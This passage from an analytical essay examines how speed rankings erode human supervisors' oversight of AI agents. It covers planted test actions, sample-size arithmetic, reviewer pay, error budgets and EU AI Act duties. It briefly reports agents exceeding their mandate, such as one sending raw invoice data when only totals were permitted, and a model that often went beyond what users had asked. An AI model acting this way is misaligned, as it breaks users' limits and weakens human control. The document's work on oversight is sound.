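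Third, a manager may hesitate to restrict a product that she helped choose for its speed. In an experiment by Barry Staw (1976), business students gave more money to a failing division if they had chosen to fund it themselves. A manager who recommended the top-ranked agent might likewise explain away its early mistakes, because restricting it would mean admitting that the ranking was a poor guide. The agent may also be hard to replace, since the chief information officers in the 2025 survey reported that switching between models was becoming harder as companies built more complicated agent workflows. However, this difficulty could make a manager more willing to restrict the agent she has, because limiting its permissions is much easier than replacing it.

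A highly ranked product may need closer supervision than the buyer planned for. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that most feedback on the second-ranked model was negative, and that the model often went beyond what users had asked for. This is one commentator's impression, and he thought the model very useful for tasks that required little judgment. But a company that had already reassigned its reviewers would find it harder to add the checks that such a model needs.

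## How to test a dashboard's effect and limit the harm

A company can test whether its dashboard has made supervisors more willing to approve risky actions. A rise in approvals in its log isn't enough evidence, because supervisors may also approve more when they are tired, when the agent has a long clean record, or when the agent has become safer. A randomized experiment can rule out these other explanations, but it requires more supervisors than many companies have.

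### Comparing ranked and unranked supervisors

Suppose a large company randomly divides its supervisors into two groups. One group sees operators ranked by tickets closed. In the other, each supervisor sees only her own agents' figures. (If the second group saw everyone's figures in alphabetical order, supervisors could work out their own places, and the experiment would measure little more than the effect of sorting.)

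Both groups review requests as usual, and the company mixes in test actions. One might be a $400 refund to a bank account that somebody changed an hour earlier. Software cancels the refund whatever the supervisor decides, so no money moves. Airport security similarly uses software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Some of the test actions should look harmless on their own, because a test that used only obvious dangers would overstate how much supervisors catch. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks fine, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice data, and the user had allowed it to send only totals.

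The company also has to count the safe requests that each group blocks. In the example below, supervisors who see the ranking block 50% of dangerous actions and the others block 60%, which could happen in two ways.

| Group | Dangerous actions blocked | Safe actions blocked | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unranked | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Ranked, if more tolerant | 50% | 2.9% | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Ranked, if worse at detection | 50% | 8.2% | 1.4 | 0.7 |

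Believing that danger is rarer also raises c, so the company should ask both groups how many requests in 1,000 they think are dangerous. It should also keep test actions rare. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe. That rate suits a short laboratory session, but supervisors who saw it on the job would learn to expect danger.

The company can estimate the approval threshold itself by ending the study with requests that show the probability of harm. This probability varies from 0.05% to 0.8% across requests, while the task's value and the possible loss stay the same. The threshold is the probability at which a group approves half of the requests. If it is 0.1% for unranked supervisors and 0.2% for ranked ones, the ranking has doubled it. Poor detection can't explain the difference, because both groups are shown the probability. But supervisors will recognize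 these requests as tests, and they may answer more cautiously than they would in real work.

### How many supervisors the test needs

If each supervisor faces one test action, detecting a fall in blocking from 60% to 50% takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

supervisors in each group. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

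Repeated tests reduce the number, but not in proportion, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. With m tests each, the company needs

385 × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] / m

supervisors per group, where ρ is the correlation between one person's results. If ρ is 0.2, twelve tests each bring the number down to 103. No number of tests could bring it below 77.

Small studies can easily be inconclusive. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions using one of four approval screens. People approved 32.5% of unsafe requests with one screen and 24.2% with another. After statistical adjustment, the difference was about 8 points, but the margin of error ranged from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point deterioration. A similar result for a company's ranking would not show that the ranking was safe.

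A company with few supervisors can test each of them both with and without the ranking, in random order. About 26 supervisors would then be enough, with 12 tests in each condition, if the ranking affects everyone equally. The main weakness is that a supervisor who saw last month that she ranked ninth of ten still knows it after the ranking is removed.

A ranking may also affect only some people. In the finance experiments, it had the largest effect on those who were behind. The company would need four times as many supervisors, or about 1,540 per group, to detect that a ranking lowers blocking by ten points more in the bottom half than in the top half.

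### Consent and staggered introduction

Supervisors should agree to the tests in advance, without learning when they will come or what they will look like. The company might tell them to expect occasional test requests over three months, promise to keep the results out of performance reviews, and explain the tests afterwards. Knowing about the tests will probably make both groups more careful, which could hide part of the ranking's effect. Secret tests would avoid this, but supervisors who later found out might suspect that every odd request was a trap.

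A company that wants all its teams to have the ranking eventually can introduce it to a few randomly chosen teams each month. It can compare each team with its own past and with teams that don't have the ranking yet. This separates the ranking's effect from changes that reach everyone at once, such as a new version of the agent. Random timing also avoids the problem with evaluating CompStat, which is that police departments chose when to adopt it.

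Assigning whole teams also makes it harder for unranked supervisors to learn their rank from colleagues. But teammates tend to behave alike, so each extra person adds less information. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the company would need about 560 supervisors per group instead of 385.

### Changing what the dashboard shows

Instead of exact ranks, a dashboard could use three bands, for operators above, within and below the range that chance would produce. For someone in the middle of a band, one more approval doesn't change her band, so r, the personal value of rising in the ranking, is close to zero. But someone just below the top band would move up a whole band with one more approval, which may tempt her more than rising a single place would. No published study appears to have tested how bands affect approvals. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, goes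 further and reports its own developers' metrics only for whole teams.

Showing violations next to speed gives supervisors a reason to care about losses that a ticket count leaves out. Software companies already do something similar. DORA, a research program at Google, recommends five measures of software delivery, which Harvey explains in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*. Three concern throughput: how long a change takes to reach users, how often the team releases changes, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. The other two concern instability: the share of releases that need immediate repair, and the share that are themselves unplanned repairs. Harvey also warns teams against turning the measures into targets or competing on them.

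According to Harvey, DORA's research has repeatedly found that speed and stability are not tradeoffs, since the best teams do well on all five measures. But this finding compares different teams, so it doesn't rule out harm from throughput rankings. A team with good automated tests can be both fast and stable, while a team that speeds up by skipping its tests may well become less stable. Amazon's comparison of fast and slow workers had the same weakness.

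DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that AI adoption is now associated with higher throughput, but still with less stable releases. It drew on responses from nearly 5,000 people (DeBellis, Storer et al., *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, 2025), but a survey can't show that AI caused either change. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that, of the ten outcomes studied, only individual effectiveness was more strongly linked to AI adoption than instability was.

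That report illustrates what it calls the "instability tax" with a company that goes from 50 releases a year to 56, while the share that fail rises from 5% to 6%. If each failure lasts four hours and an hour of downtime costs $100,000, the annual cost of failures rises from $1 million to about $1.34 million. In another of the report's examples, six extra features bring in almost $1 million, which would more than cover that increase. But a dashboard that tracked only releases would show a 12% improvement and omit the 34% rise in failures.

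The instability may be temporary. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) analyzed more than 22 million automated software builds from August 2026 and found that success rates on the main version of the code had recovered from a five-year low, though most teams weren't delivering faster. Confident Commit is a newsletter that publishes data from CircleCI, which sells build software. Companies also strengthen their checks when volume rises. *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Spotify reviewed its quality and reliability controls after AI more than doubled the number of code changes it accepted each month.

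Operators might relabel wrong refunds, as some police officers did with crimes. Someone whose own position doesn't depend on the number of wrong refunds should therefore count them.

A simpler change is to stop the clock while an agent waits for an answer. In the earlier example, the agent that finished 96 tasks instead of 120 spent 96 of its 480 minutes waiting. It finished 15 tasks per hour of work, the same as the agent that never asked. An operator could abuse this change by having her agent escalate difficult tickets to protect its score, so the company should check a sample of escalations. It should also report waiting time separately, as a measure of how quickly supervisors respond.

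### Who approves, and for what pay

In the finance experiments, flat pay seemed to weaken the effect of rank, although the evidence was tentative. But flat pay also gives a supervisor little reason to read requests carefully. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain why with a model of someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own. If she cares only about her payoff, she accepts when

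P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

where P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of her effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose she would be right 85% of the time and the AI 80%, her effort costs 1 cent, and the reward and penalty add up to 10 cents. She accepts any answer with at least a 75% chance of being right, so she relies on the AI although she is more accurate. With no reward or penalty at all, even a tiny effort is reason enough to accept.

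Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for correct answers that people work out themselves. In the model, a bonus of λ / P(H), about 1.2 cents here, removes the bias toward the AI. They tested two versions of the bonus on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. The static bonus was available for every picture, and the dynamic bonus only when the AI was unsure. The maximum payout was the same in all three groups.

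| Pay | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Pictures finished | Worked alone but gave the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6p per correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 | 17.3% |
| 3p, plus a static bonus of 3p | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 | 45.4% |
| 3p, plus a dynamic bonus of 6p | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 | 31.8% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI. But many people with the static bonus apparently copied the AI's answer after choosing to work alone, and some said they did it for the money. Some of the matching answers were honest, since people working alone will often reach the same answer as a correct AI.

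It is doubtful that the dynamic bonus improved accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain as statistically significant, but they put it at only 0.09 standard deviations, which in groups of 60 would normally be well within the range of chance. The dynamic bonus also increased mental effort and slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by pictures finished gives roughly 17.0 correct answers per person with the static bonus, 16.3 with ordinary pay and 15.4 with the dynamic bonus. A dashboard that ranked the three schemes by correct answers would therefore put the static bonus first, even though people gamed it most.

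A bonus for supervisors could fail in similar ways. If the company paid supervisors for each dangerous action they blocked, they could earn more by blocking everything. Flat pay with regular feedback on how they handle planted test actions, both dangerous and safe, seems less open to abuse, though the experiment didn't test it.

The company could also assign approvals to people who aren't responsible for output. This would remove r from the approval threshold, but it might also remove b, the value of the task to the person deciding. An approver who gains nothing from a completed refund and takes the blame for a wrong one has a threshold of zero, so she would refuse every request that carried any risk. To prevent this, the company would have to count unnecessary refusals as mistakes too.

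Separate approvers also need real power. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or require it to redo its work, and that they treat oversight as part of the job instead of adding it to a full workload. Even then, approving requests all day may be hard to do well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They wanted to contribute something meaningful, such as deciding borderline cases.

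Automated checks could let people concentrate on plans, which they are quite willing to reject, and on steps that could cause serious loss. Anthropic's check blocked far more planted commands than its human testers did. Hossain and colleagues built a different kind of check, which records where each file came from and compares the agent's next action with the user's instructions. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked everything it flagged or couldn't assess, the rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with little harm to legitimate work. But a check like this works only if the company has stated its rules clearly.

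The design of the approval screen affects the decisions that are still left to people. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original instructions and a statement of how the action related to earlier steps approved 24.2%, but they also blocked more safe requests (14.2% instead of 8.3%). Based on the pooled results, d′, which measures how well people distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, and c, which reflects how much evidence they needed to refuse, fell from about 0.75 to 0.2. The typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, so a company that ranked its approvers by speed would penalize those who used the better screen.

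### An error budget for agents

The measures described so far still let speed make up for harm. An error budget limits how many errors are acceptable, however fast the work is done. The idea comes from site reliability engineering, Google's approach to keeping online services running. A company chooses a service level objective, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly. The remaining 0.1% is the budget, which allows 1,000 errors in a million requests.

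Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) requires a team that has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks to halt all changes except urgent fixes and security updates until the service meets its objective again. The policy is meant to give the team permission to stop adding features and work on reliability, not to punish it. Some causes are exempt, such as a company-wide network failure, and the chief technology officer settles disputes.

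For AI agents, the error budget might be two serious violations per 10,000 actions. An agent that exceeded it would lose its permission to act without approval, even if it closed more tickets than any other. The manager wouldn't have to decide whether 300 extra tickets make up for a third wrong payment. As with Google's services, this works only if everyone agrees on the limit beforehand. Google's *Implementing SLOs* lists conditions for adopting an error budget, including a written policy and a commitment to use the budget in decisions.

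Serious violations are so rare that chance strongly affects which agents exceed the limit. The table shows how often agents with different true violation rates would exceed it if violations occurred independently.

| True violations per 10,000 actions | Over the limit after 1,000 actions | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | Under 1% |
| 2 | 18% | 32% | 44% |
| 4 | 33% | 76% | Over 99% |
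| 10 | 63% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

After 10,000 actions, an agent that is twice as dangerous as the limit allows has about a 25% chance of keeping its permissions, and one that is twice as safe as required has an 8% chance of losing them. Using 100,000 actions makes the test much more accurate, but an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day needs 50 days to reach that number, and the company may have changed the agent by then.

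Clustered errors make the budget even harder to interpret. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) found in two sets of agent records that a model predicted errors better when it took account of recent ones. One set came from the workplace tasks by Li and colleagues, in which performance targets conflicted with rules. The analysis was exploratory, and the smaller set had only 52 errors in the sessions used for testing. But if violations came in bursts of four, an agent at twice the limit would stay within its budget over 10,000 actions 37% of the time, instead of 24%. Clustering also makes a recent violation a stronger sign that more will follow, which is a reason to restrict the agent promptly.

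The company can improve the test by combining the records of identical copies of an agent. It can also set a second budget for near misses and minor violations, which are more common. It should count violations per 10,000 refunds rather than per 10,000 actions, because an operator could lower the second rate by having her agent perform thousands of harmless searches.

The company must also decide how long a restriction lasts. Google Cloud (2018) noted that with a rolling window, a single major outage could halt a team's releases for a month, which may be unacceptable in practice. It suggested at least slowing releases sharply in such cases, and returning to normal only once the team had rebuilt about 20% of its budget. An agent could similarly regain permission for small refunds first. The word "budget" is itself risky, because an operator with two unused violations at the end of the month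 may feel free to take chances.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine.

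Under Article 26, organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

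Neither article mentions performance targets or pay for overseers. Faas and colleagues cite Sterz and others, who argue that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. The two articles mostly address power and knowledge. A company could probably comply with both and still rank its trained, authorized approvers by how fast they clear requests, which would weaken their intention to look for problems. Unlike the two articles, the EU's Platform Work Directive protects people from punishment for overriding the software.

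The Act's high-risk categories include AI used for hiring, credit scoring and some safety functions, so an agent that refunds customers probably falls outside them. They also include AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, which could cover a dashboard that uses AI to score operators. A dashboard that only counts tickets probably isn't an AI system.

An amendment has postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

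### Lost output and hidden weaknesses

These precautions reduce output, but the loss can be much smaller than the 24 tasks a day in the earlier example. If an automated check immediately settles four in five of the agent's questions and a person answers the rest in 10 minutes, the agent finishes about 114 tasks a day instead of 120. The better approval screen adds about 17 seconds per request, or 27 minutes a day for 96 requests. The precautions are worthwhile only if they prevent enough harm to justify the lost output and added time. A company can reasonably skip most of them for agents that can't do much damage, such as those that only draft replies for a person to send.

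Removing rankings could also remove a useful source of motivation, as the German warehouse suggests. A company could show rankings only to operators who spend their time improving instructions, since they may benefit more from a comparison than people who approve requests. This isn't possible in a small company where the same person does both jobs.

Without comparisons, a company might keep a poor agent for months, so whoever buys and replaces agents needs them. A monthly report could provide them, with adjustments for task difficulty, violations alongside speed, and a margin of error for each figure. The person approving a refund doesn't need that information on her screen. If the dashboard grouped agents into bands, a very weak agent would still appear in the lowest one. Bands would hide small differences, but an exact weekly ranking can't reliably show those either.
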